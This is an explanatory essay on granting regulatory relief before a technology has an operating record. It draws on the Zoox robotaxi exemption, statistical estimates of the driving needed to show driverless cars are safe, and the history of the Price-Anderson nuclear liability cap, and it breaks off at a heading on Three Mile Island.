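# Should exemptions and safe harbors be granted before a technology has an operating record?

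## What exemptions, safe harbors and sandboxes do

Regulatory relief is any legal measure that frees a firm from a rule, a penalty or a lawsuit it would otherwise face. Exemptions, liability caps, bans on new rules and supervised test programs called sandboxes are forms of it. Governments have granted relief to nuclear power, commercial spaceflight, drones, driverless cars and financial technology, and some now offer it to artificial intelligence. Much of it was early relief, granted before the technology had an operating record. An operating record is data on harms and failures from real use, along with the amount of use, so that their rates can be calculated. The amount of use is called exposure and might be measured in miles driven, reactor-years or customers served.

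Forms of relief differ greatly in which obligations they remove. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, exempted a robotaxi made by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox from parts of eight federal standards, including the one for brakes. The grant (NHTSA, 2026) made possible what Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) describes as limited commercial deployment. Zoox still has to recall defective cars. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*, reported such a recall two weeks before the grant. Zoox's cars on public roads had been running under an earlier exemption for demonstrations since August 2025, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Exempts Amazon's Steering-Wheel-Free Zoox Robotaxi*. Injured people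 can also sue. Under the U.S. Code, even a maker that meets every federal car standard remains liable at common law, the judge-made law of negligence and defective products. The exemption provision, the U.S. Code's *General exemptions*, contains no protection against lawsuits.

The owner of an American nuclear reactor must meet every safety rule for the plant, but since 1957 federal law has capped what the industry must pay for an accident, whatever the damage.

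### What each form removes

| Form of relief | What it removes | What a firm usually has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption or waiver | A specified rule, for a named party, usually on conditions | Equivalent safety, and a benefit to the public interest |
| No-action letter | The expectation of enforcement over a described product | That the product works as described, and often that the law is unclear |
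| Safe harbor | Lawsuits or penalties, for anyone who meets stated conditions | That it met the conditions |
| Liability cap | Whatever part of a damages bill lies above a legal limit | That it belongs to the covered class, often with proof of insurance |
| Rulemaking ban | The regulator's power to write a rule | Nothing |
| Preemption | State law, which federal law overrides | Nothing |
| Regulatory sandbox | Selected rules, for selected firms testing on real users under supervision, for a limited time | A new product, a benefit to users, and safeguards for them |

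A sunset clause, which ends a law or program on a set date unless someone renews it, can be attached to any of these.

Car law alone contains several versions of the "equivalent safety" test. NHTSA must always find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest and the safety statute, and the manufacturer must also meet one of four grounds. Zoox claimed, under one of them, that compliance would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as compliant ones. A company testing a new safety feature must show that the feature is at least as safe as the standard it replaces. An exemption for a low-emission car need only "not unreasonably lower" safety. A small manufacturer that pleads economic hardship, after trying in good faith to comply, does not have to show equivalent safety. Under federal trucking law, as OpenJurist reproduces it, officials may waive a rule for up to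 three months, for a unique event, if the waiver is "likely to achieve" equal or greater safety.

None of these tests requires an operating record. An applicant using the same ground as Zoox must supply a detailed analysis, which can rest on engineering tests and argument. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) suggests that makers of driverless cars also describe the miles their systems have driven and list any incidents that caused death or injury, but it does not require them to, so a finding of equivalent safety for a new kind of vehicle is mostly a forecast.

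No-action letters and safe harbors both leave the underlying rule in place, but a safe harbor gives a firm more dependable protection. A regulator can usually change its mind after sending a no-action letter, and the letter seldom binds other agencies or private plaintiffs. A firm can invoke a safe harbor in court without having asked anyone first. Under American copyright law, for example, a website that meets certain conditions, including promptly removing infringing material after notice, does not owe damages for what its users posted. The effect of a safe harbor depends almost entirely on how the legislature drafts the conditions. If they are easy to meet and have little to do with the harm, a firm can qualify for protection while doing little to prevent that harm.

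A rulemaking ban is the most unusual of the group because it blocks rules that nobody has written. Congress used one for passenger safety in commercial spaceflight. Firms don't apply for it, so no official decides whether a particular operator should get it.

Preemption is not always relief from regulation. Under the federal car statute, no state may keep a different standard for an aspect of performance that a federal standard already covers, according to a Justice Department brief in the Supreme Court case *Geier v. American Honda*. The federal rule replaces the state one, whereas preemption without a federal standard leaves no rule at either level. Preemption can also block lawsuits. Congress had expressly preserved common-law liability in the car statute, yet in 2000 the Court blocked Geier's claim over a missing airbag because the federal rule of the time had deliberately left carmakers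 a choice of restraints. A clause that preserves lawsuits therefore gives injured people good but incomplete protection.

### Why legislatures act early

Old rules were often written for machines that a person operates. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) describes federal car standards as "primarily designed around human-driven vehicles". The standards require wipers and defrosters so that a driver can see out, and a tire placard on the driver's side. Zoox told regulators that its car lacks the required brake pedal because no human will ever drive it, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). Waiving such a rule might not reduce safety at all, but that depends on which part the regulator waives, since the brake standard also covers how well a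 car stops.

The regulator could instead rewrite the rule, as NHTSA has begun to do. In June 2026 it proposed separate brake requirements for vehicles with and without manual controls, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Rewriting a rule is slow, and an exemption can apply until the new rule is ready. But exemptions have also been slow. When NHTSA announced a faster process in June 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said critics were right to complain that the exemption procedure took years.

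Another reason to grant protection early is to attract investment. A company that must spend heavily for years before it sells anything wants to know in advance which rules will apply and how large a damages award it might face. Reactor builders made this case to Congress in the 1950s. It is a serious argument about whether a technology gets built, but it has no bearing on whether the technology is safe. It also makes caution harder, because a promise firm enough to reassure investors will be hard for the legislature to take back.

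The most direct argument for early relief is that a technology can't build an operating record until someone is allowed to operate it. From 2016 through 2025, NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported driverless vehicles for research and demonstrations in 31 states. Without those exemptions or similar ones, the vehicles would have stayed on test tracks.

However, permission alone does not produce an operating record. Until NHTSA issued a standing order on crash reporting in 2021, it learned of crashes involving automated driving haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that volunteered the information. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems by the end of that year. Those reports are still an incomplete record, because calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven.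 Showing that rare harms occur at a low rate takes far more driving than a small early fleet can do.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while the technology can still be changed, and that this rarely happens. Early on, they can control the technology but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

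It is hard to learn a new technology's effects by study alone. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later restatement in a law review, explains that young technologies keep changing and that their effects appear only after people have deployed them at scale and arranged businesses and habits around them. The widespread use that reveals a technology's effects therefore also makes the technology difficult to change.

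Both sides in arguments over early relief can use this dilemma. Supporters can argue that a regulator who knows little will probably write a bad rule, while opponents can argue that a rule would be easiest to impose early. The dilemma also applies to the relief itself. A legislature grants it when it knows least, firms invest because of it, and by the time evidence arrives those firms have a strong reason to defend it.

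Collingridge proposed several ways around his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma constantly and engage much less with the rest of his work. He suggested keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to depend on any single one, and preferring systems made of many small units over a few very large, specialized and expensive ones. He also looked for technologies that would perform tolerably even if the original decision turned out to be wrong, and for ways to manage entrenchment as it set in. All of these strategies emphasize corrigibility, the ease with which people can discover a mistake and undo it.

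According to the same work, even when operational knowledge of a new technology is lacking, knowledge about similar decisions on earlier technologies may be enough to avoid the biggest mistakes. That is a reason to study decisions about reactors, rockets and drones before deciding whether to grant relief to a newer technology, though how similar the cases are will always be open to dispute.

### The permissive and precautionary cases

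Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, popularized the permissive position in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He holds that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them must first make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. His main argument is that delay causes harm that nobody sees. The victims of a crash caused by a new machine can be identified, but if a regulator delays the machine for ten years, nobody counts the deaths it would have prevented. Regulators who are blamed only for the visible victims will tend to delay too long, and planning for every imaginable disaster rules out many good outcomes along with the bad. If harm does occur, courts, recalls and fraud law can deal with it, with the advantage that people then know what actually happened.

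The precautionary position starts from harms that remedies such as compensation cannot repair. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 environment conference, contains a moderate version: where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A stronger version, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The best argument for precaution is that compensation cannot bring back the dead, that some harms are so slow or widespread that no victim can prove who caused them, and that others exceed everything the responsible company owns. The people exposed often have not agreed to the risk and gain little from it. On this view, the company should produce the evidence first because it knows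 most about the product and will collect the profit.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein raised the best-known objection to strong precaution, which is that delay also carries risks, so a principle that forbids every risky course forbids delay too. The permissive case has a comparable weakness, since it depends on mistakes being small and reversible and on courts and recalls working afterward. That reasoning supports exemptions that leave liability intact fairly well, but it supports liability caps poorly, because a cap removes part of the remedy that was supposed to make advance permission unnecessary.

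### Six features of a grant

People who argue about "relief" in general tend to overlook these differences. Six features are enough to describe any grant: what it waives, how many may use it, when it ends, what data users must report, who can revoke it, and who pays for harm.

Exemptions and similar measures differ in how much they waive. Zoox's exemption covers listed parts of eight numbered standards, and the law requires a permanent label on each car identifying those standards. A rulemaking ban may cover a whole subject, including hazards that nobody has thought of yet. Limiting the number of users reduces the damage a bad decision can do, but it also slows the growth of the operating record because the technology gets less use. Zoox, for example, may put no more than 2,500 exempt cars into commercial use in any 12 months.

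Exempted products can stay in use after an exemption's end date. Zoox's exemption runs until July 31, 2028, but that date limits only when the cars can be built. Cars built before then, potentially 5,000 of them, can stay on the road under the terms of the grant for the rest of their working lives. If Zoox files a proper renewal application at least 60 days before the deadline, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides.

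Regulatory relief produces useful evidence only if companies have to report both harms and exposure (how much the technology is used), and someone outside the company sees the figures. NHTSA says its follow-up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. Individual crash reports are enough for that kind of follow-up, but comparing crash rates with those of human drivers also requires data on miles driven.

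The power to revoke comes closest to Collingridge's corrigibility. NHTSA can end or modify a car exemption that no longer serves the public interest or that the applicant obtained with false information, and any interested person may petition it to do so. In the past, NHTSA seldom attached conditions to these exemptions, and those conditions stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle. Zoox's grant instead works through operating authorizations, which NHTSA can widen as the technology improves or change when safety problems appear. When a statute grants the relief, as with a liability cap or a ban on rulemaking, only the legislature can change or withdraw it.

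The cost of harm may fall on the company, its insurers, taxpayers or the injured person. Under an exemption like Zoox's, ordinary liability law determines who pays. Under a liability cap, victims bear any losses above the limit unless the government covers them.

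## How much operating experience it takes to show that a technology is safe

A regulator who refuses relief until an operating record exists may be asking for something no company can supply. When a harm is rare, a small fleet or a short trial will usually produce no instance of it, whether the technology is safe or dangerous, so the regulator learns little from a clean result. Under simple assumptions, the regulator can calculate fairly exactly how much use would be enough to show that the technology is safe.

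### The failure-free formula

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. Its chance of completing one mile without a fatal crash is R = 1 − F, and its chance of completing n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If a car with failure rate F would manage n clean miles only 5% of the time, then n clean miles are good evidence that the true rate is lower than F. For a confidence level C, the tester needs Rⁿ to be no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of miles:

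n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so the required exposure without harm is about 3/F. This approximation works for any measure of exposure. For example, ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without harm.

Here, "95% confidence" means that a product exactly as unsafe as the limit allows would have failed the test 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the product is safe, which also depends on what people knew about it before the test.

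### Deaths, injuries and crashes

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organization RAND, applied the formula to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet drove roughly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

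Even 275 million miles without a death would establish only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself to within 20%, a tester would have to count about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count is inversely proportional to its square root. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, that many deaths would occur over about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles if they are truly 20% safer, and 215 billion if they are 5% safer.

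The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence, with the time their 100 cars would take. The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
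| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Demanding an operating record may be reasonable or unreasonable, depending on the harm. A company can produce a record on injuries in a pilot program, but not one on deaths. A good injury record also doesn't establish that deaths will be rare, since a vehicle that avoids ordinary collisions might still have a few unusual and severe ones. The record of human drivers, used for comparison, is also uncertain. Official statistics may miss a quarter of injuries and a larger share of crashes, and the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles as recently as 1994.

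The 400-year figure assumes a fleet of 100 cars, and a larger fleet would cover the miles sooner. On a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the figure silly because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who works on software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that a regulator first has to decide whether to allow mass operation, which is a different task from judging a fleet already in mass operation. He compared it to certifying an airliner. Most large airliners have turned out to be very safe, but the aviation authority has to tell in advance whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

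The 2,500 cars that Zoox may deploy in a year would cover 275 million miles in about six months if they drove nonstop, as RAND assumes, and probably within a few years on a realistic schedule. If nobody died in those miles, an exemption capped at that size could show that the cars are about as safe as human drivers. Showing a 20% improvement would take too long to be useful.

### An invented reactor and an invented sandbox

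If a reactor's designer claims one serious accident per 10,000 years of operation, confirming the claim by the same formula takes about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, or 300 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. If ten early reactors ran for ten years each without an accident, the regulator could rule out only rates worse than about one accident in 33 reactor-years, which is 300 times the claimed rate. A regulator that licensed the design on that record would be relying almost entirely on engineering analysis to support the claim.

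Suppose a financial firm serves 1,000 customers in a sandbox and nobody reports harm. That is decent evidence against common harms, because a problem affecting one customer in 100 would almost certainly have appeared. But the result is also compatible with harm to about one customer in 333, which would mean about 3,000 harmed customers if the firm then signed up a million people. If only one harmed customer in ten complains, that figure rises to 30,000. The trial would also miss losses that take longer to appear than the sandbox lasts. And a single faulty rule could hurt many customers at once, which breaks the formula's assumption that failures are independent.

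Civil aviation regulators faced this problem long before driverless cars. Their rules require that catastrophic failures have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Confirming this from operation alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or roughly 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the most critical software often has requirements that no one can show it meets.

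According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), aviation authorities do not ask for a statistical demonstration against design faults, and instead accept evidence that the developer followed high-quality practices. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues prefer the British approach, though they note that it usually covers individual protection systems with less extreme targets.

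### The cost of waiting

Kalra and Groves's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND report, partly answers Thierer's complaint that nobody counts the deaths caused by delay. It compares a policy that admits driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that hold them back until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any of the conditions Kalra and Groves explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

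RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

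These results depend on the model's assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve. Users enter their own hypotheses, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The most important assumption is that the cars are already safer than human drivers on the first day, so every mile they take over saves lives in expectation. This makes it hard for waiting to save more lives than early deployment. The other assumption is that use speeds up improvement. Waiting would cause few extra deaths if developers could make the cars much safer without wide deployment, but Kalra and Groves considered that implausible.

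Verifying that cars meet the entry condition, a death rate 10% lower than that of human drivers, would take about 51 billion miles under the formula behind the 11-billion-mile figure. RAND says there is no accepted method for telling whether a car is safer than a human driver. Groves relied on expert opinion, telling Medical Xpress (2017) that the industry and observers were "quite confident" that existing development methods could produce cars safer than the average person. If they were wrong and the first cars were 10% worse, early deployment would cause more deaths at first and save lives overall only if the cars improved as expected. Strigini points to the ethical problem of shifting risk between present and future users.

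Kalra and Groves had reservations about the most permissive policy. Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry. The report, which Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes, suggests that a middle ground between slightly better and nearly perfect may save the most lives. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle developer, and said that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the work.

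The report makes a good case against demanding near perfection. It offers much weaker support for early relief when nobody has good reason to think the new product is at least as safe as what it replaces.

### What prior evidence can add

Evidence that a car is safe can come from sources other than road driving. Kalra and Paddock's formula treats mileage as the only evidence about a car, although engineers have usually tested it for years. An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine the two, starting with a probability that the car is safe and updating it as the car drives. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can justify so much detail. When there are hardly any failures to learn from, those unjustified details may determine the result.

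Researchers at City and elsewhere developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only a limited belief that they can defend, then uses the least favorable result from all the starting distributions consistent with that belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the RAND example. If an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million.

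The gap is easier to understand as odds. In the worst case, all the assessor's doubt is about whether the car is slightly more dangerous than a human driver, since that kind of unsafe car is the hardest to detect. An assessor with 90% confidence starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favor of safety and needs 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, so clean driving has to roughly double the odds. For an assessor who starts at 1 to 9, it has to multiply them by 171.

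This reduces the driving required, but no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that a vehicle is safer than the engineering goal the assessor started with. Once deaths occur, the conservative method can also require far more miles than the classical one. To show that vehicles are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion in RAND's analysis.

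To justify the 90%, Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. Because it would not use machine learning, engineers could verify it by established methods. But Bishop and colleagues point out that how well a safety monitor works depends on the particular car it monitors, so adding one does not reduce the effort of demonstrating safety statistically. Strigini concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

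### When the product changes

These calculations are simplest when the car and its driving conditions stay the same, but companies update their software and move into new cities. A software recall like the one Zoox issued over smoke presumably makes the cars safer, but it also means that the earlier miles were driven by a slightly different product.

Zhao and colleagues quantify the loss. Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the old version's entire requirement because the strong engineering belief applied only to the old version, while the assessor credits the new one only with probably being no worse.

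Past evidence of safety also counts for less when the surroundings change, even if the car stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) modeled a car moving from winter to summer driving in one city, assuming 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios were worth only about 120 summer ones. They criticize the common practice of either counting old evidence in full or discarding it all.

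An operating record remains more useful after some changes than after others. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) covers cases where engineers can show that a new version is very probably at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. Earlier driving then supports considerably stronger claims about the new version's safety, especially for the period just after the change. A developer who makes small, well-documented changes can rely on more of the earlier record than one who retrains the whole system.

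To make these distinctions, the regulator needs records that show which version drove which miles and what kind of failure occurred. A braking monitor, for example, can fail by stopping the car for no reason or by missing a real hazard. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records that don't separate these two kinds of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

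### Tests, simulation and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can combine design analysis, component tests, simulation and road driving, and it makes specific claims that outsiders can dispute. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses conservative Bayesian inference to show that high prior confidence could reduce the required test driving to a feasible amount. A developer can also make a more limited claim. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, for vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural settings, a strong prior belief and fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles could support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 miles.

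Developers can test cars over far more miles in simulation than on the road. By 2020 Waymo, Google's former driverless-car project, had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven just over 20 million on real roads. Simulation lets engineers repeat dangerous situations that a real car might meet once in years. If this improves the cars enough, it weakens Kalra and Groves's assumption that progress needs wide deployment. But simulated miles are evidence of how a car will perform on the road only to the extent that the simulator matches real conditions, and its designers may not have thought to include the events that matter most.

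Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain even after developers used all these methods. They recommended pilot studies, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers, and rules that regulators plan from the outset to revise as evidence arrives. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) proposes deploying when expected safety is acceptable, provided the developer has done rigorous engineering and validation, has a sound safety culture and uses what happens on the road to revise the design.

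Bishop and colleagues offer a way to decide how fast such a deployment should grow. They calculate how much further the fleet can drive before the probability of an accident exceeds an agreed limit, rather than its lifetime accident rate. Each accident-free stretch extends that distance, but a company that doubles its fleet covers it in half the time. A fixed cap on fleet size limits the risk only crudely, whereas their method would let the permitted fleet grow as accident-free miles accumulated, at a pace the regulator could calculate in advance.

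## The 1957 cap on liability for nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2, 1957, when, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, private companies had not yet built a nuclear power plant. It capped at $560 million the total damages that a reactor's owner, builders and suppliers could owe the public for one accident. Its sponsors, Senator Clinton Anderson and Representative Melvin Price, gave it a ten-year term. Congress has kept renewing it, and it now runs until the end of 2065.

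### Insurance without loss data

The federal government had a monopoly on American nuclear power until 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC both promoted and regulated the industry. At the hearings on private ownership, Francis McCune of General Electric warned that an accident could cost more than the total assets of the company responsible or its insurer.

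In 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to let them study its records. They reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry, and they had no history of claims to calculate a premium from. That autumn they thought they could offer $25 million of liability cover per plant. Insurers raised this to $60 million by forming pools, far more than they had offered against any earlier hazard. They expected to offer more as experience with reactors accumulated.

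Earle Mills, president of the engineering company Foster Wheeler, wanted the government to cover the rest only until experience reduced the risks to "reasonable commercial dimensions". Some companies were prepared to start without that cover. The president of Consolidated Edison said a lack of insurance would not delay the reactor his company was planning, though it might deter smaller firms.

Before voting, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked the AEC how likely a major accident was and how much damage it could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a report known as WASH-740. In their worst case, a reactor with no containment building released a large amount of radioactivity in very unfavorable weather, causing 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. They guessed that each reactor's annual probability of a major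 accident was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but warned that there was too little operating experience to support a dependable statistical estimate. By the failure-free formula, confirming even the higher of those probabilities would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a major accident.

WASH-740 had little effect on the bill. The committee's staff director, James Ramey, suggested a compromise in which the government would add $500 million to the insurers' $60 million. The AEC and industry wanted no limit on the government's share, while some members of Congress objected to an unlimited commitment. Representative Chet Holifield, who had sat on the committee, later called the $500 million figure arbitrary. The damage in WASH-740's worst case was 12.5 times the combined limit, and if losses exceeded that limit, victims would have to ask Congress for help.

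### Who would pay today

Suppose an accident at a large American reactor caused $20 billion of damage to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the amounts that each party would pay. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975.)

The plant's own liability insurance would cover the first $500 million. Only American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells this insurance, and a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for it.

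Next, the owners of all the country's large reactors would contribute, whether or not they had anything to do with the accident. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. They can reach about $158 million per reactor, which would raise about $15 billion from the 95 reactors in the scheme. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

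If that was not enough, a court could order a 5% surcharge of $7.9 million per reactor, which would raise another $750 million. This would bring the total to $16.3 billion, the limit on liability (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

Congress would decide whether to cover the remaining $3.7 billion. The law commits Congress to consider further relief but doesn't specify where the money would come from. Before payments exceed 15% of the total, a federal court must approve a plan for dividing the fund, so that the first claimants don't exhaust it.

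Victims do not have to work out which company was to blame, because the operator's cover extends to anyone legally liable, including designers and suppliers. After a serious release of radiation, a victim has to prove only the injury, its cost and its cause. Under this arrangement, the owner of a single reactor would pay about $166 million toward a $16.3 billion accident at its own plant, or 1% of the cost, apart from its insurance premiums.

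### From a ten-year term to a forty-year one

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the NRC, lists the amendments. The table adds the main reason supporters gave for each.

| Year | New expiry | Reason given | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1977 | Companies still would not build reactors without a cap | Federal share falls as private insurance rises above $60 million |
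| 1966 | None | State liability law was unsettled | Victims of a serious accident need not prove fault |
| 1975 | 1987 | Suppliers wanted a way out of contracts if the cap ended | Retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor |
| 1988 | 2002 | Industry still needed a cap, and victims needed a larger fund | Premiums of up to $63 million, plus the 5% surcharge |
| 2005 | 2025 | Companies would not take part without a cap | Premiums of up to $95.8 million, with later increases for inflation |
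| 2024 | 2065 | Investors in new reactor designs wanted certainty | A 40-year extension |

The first renewal drew an objection that critics still make. In 1964 John Saylor, a congressman from Pennsylvania coal country, asked why taxpayers should insure reactors that the industry and the AEC both called safe. To prepare for the renewal, the AEC had Brookhaven update WASH-740. The scientists again declined to estimate the probability of an accident because they had so little data. Because the newer reactors were larger, the estimated worst case rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The AEC did not publish those figures at the time.

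In 1975 Congress kept the limit at $560 million, partly because a Senate committee had concluded that accidents were less likely and less harmful than people had thought. But Congress began moving the cost from taxpayers to reactor owners. Every new reactor added $5 million to the owners' fund, and when the 80th large reactor received its license in November 1982, the fund and private insurance together reached $560 million. Federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended that month. It still covers reactors under 100 megawatts, which include university research reactors and could include some of the new small designs.

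The part of the Price-Anderson Act that put public money at risk mostly ended after 25 years, while the cap continued. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) reports that the cap lapsed in 1987–88 and again after 2002. Those lapses are poor evidence of whether the industry could do without the cap, since existing reactors stayed covered and nobody was ordering new ones.

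A draft of the 2021 NRC report recommended renewing the Act for ten years, so that Congress could reconsider it once the effects of plant closures and new reactor designs were clearer. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, argued for a longer extension in *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, because investment in advanced reactors required certainty about liability. Congress extended the Act for 40 years in a spending law. Gilinsky's *Senate extends nuclear liability-limiting law without public scrutiny* (2023) had criticized an earlier version that the Senate attached to a defense bill, and Beyond Nuclear's *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* complained that the House voted without a public hearing.

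A longer operating record might justify a longer renewal, but the record has not had the effect Mills predicted. Insurers now sell slightly less cover in real terms than they offered before the industry existed, since the $60 million they offered in 1957 would be worth more than $500 million in 2019 dollars. The rarity of severe accidents probably explains part of this. American reactors add fewer than 100 reactor-years of experience annually, which is enough to learn a good deal about minor accidents but very little about the catastrophe that worried insurers in 1955.

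### The Supreme Court's reasoning

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor organization and 40 people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap, and they won in the district court. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), the court held that the Act allowed the destruction of property without compensation and irrationally put the cost of accidents on a few citizens. It also found that the cap encouraged irresponsibility about safety.

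The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Duke Power* (1978). To bring the case, the plaintiffs had to show that the cap was harming them, so these opponents of the plants argued that nobody would build them without it. The Court accepted this, relying largely on what industry witnesses had told Congress. Duke Power's executive vice president was less categorical, testifying that he would recommend going ahead without the Act, but that several suppliers had told him they would not take part.

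On the main question, the Court treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which judges strike down only if it is arbitrary or irrational. It described the $560 million as a "starting point" and accepted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. It found the limit reasonable because it considered a larger accident extremely unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one occurred. In exchange for their right to sue without limit, victims also received a guaranteed fund and did not have to prove fault, whereas an unlimited claim against a bankrupt utility might be worth very little.

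The Court answered the argument about safety by saying that the cap did not change the licensing process, in which regulators reviewed each plant in detail before it could be built or run. The Court also said the utility had a strong reason to be careful, because it would suffer perhaps the largest losses in an accident and might go bankrupt.

The argument that relied on licensing was stronger in 1978 than it would have been in 1957, because Congress built up much of the regulation after it capped liability. When the AEC designed its licensing program in 1955, its general manager told the commissioners that the program was meant to interfere in licensees' business "as little as possible".

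### Three Mile Island

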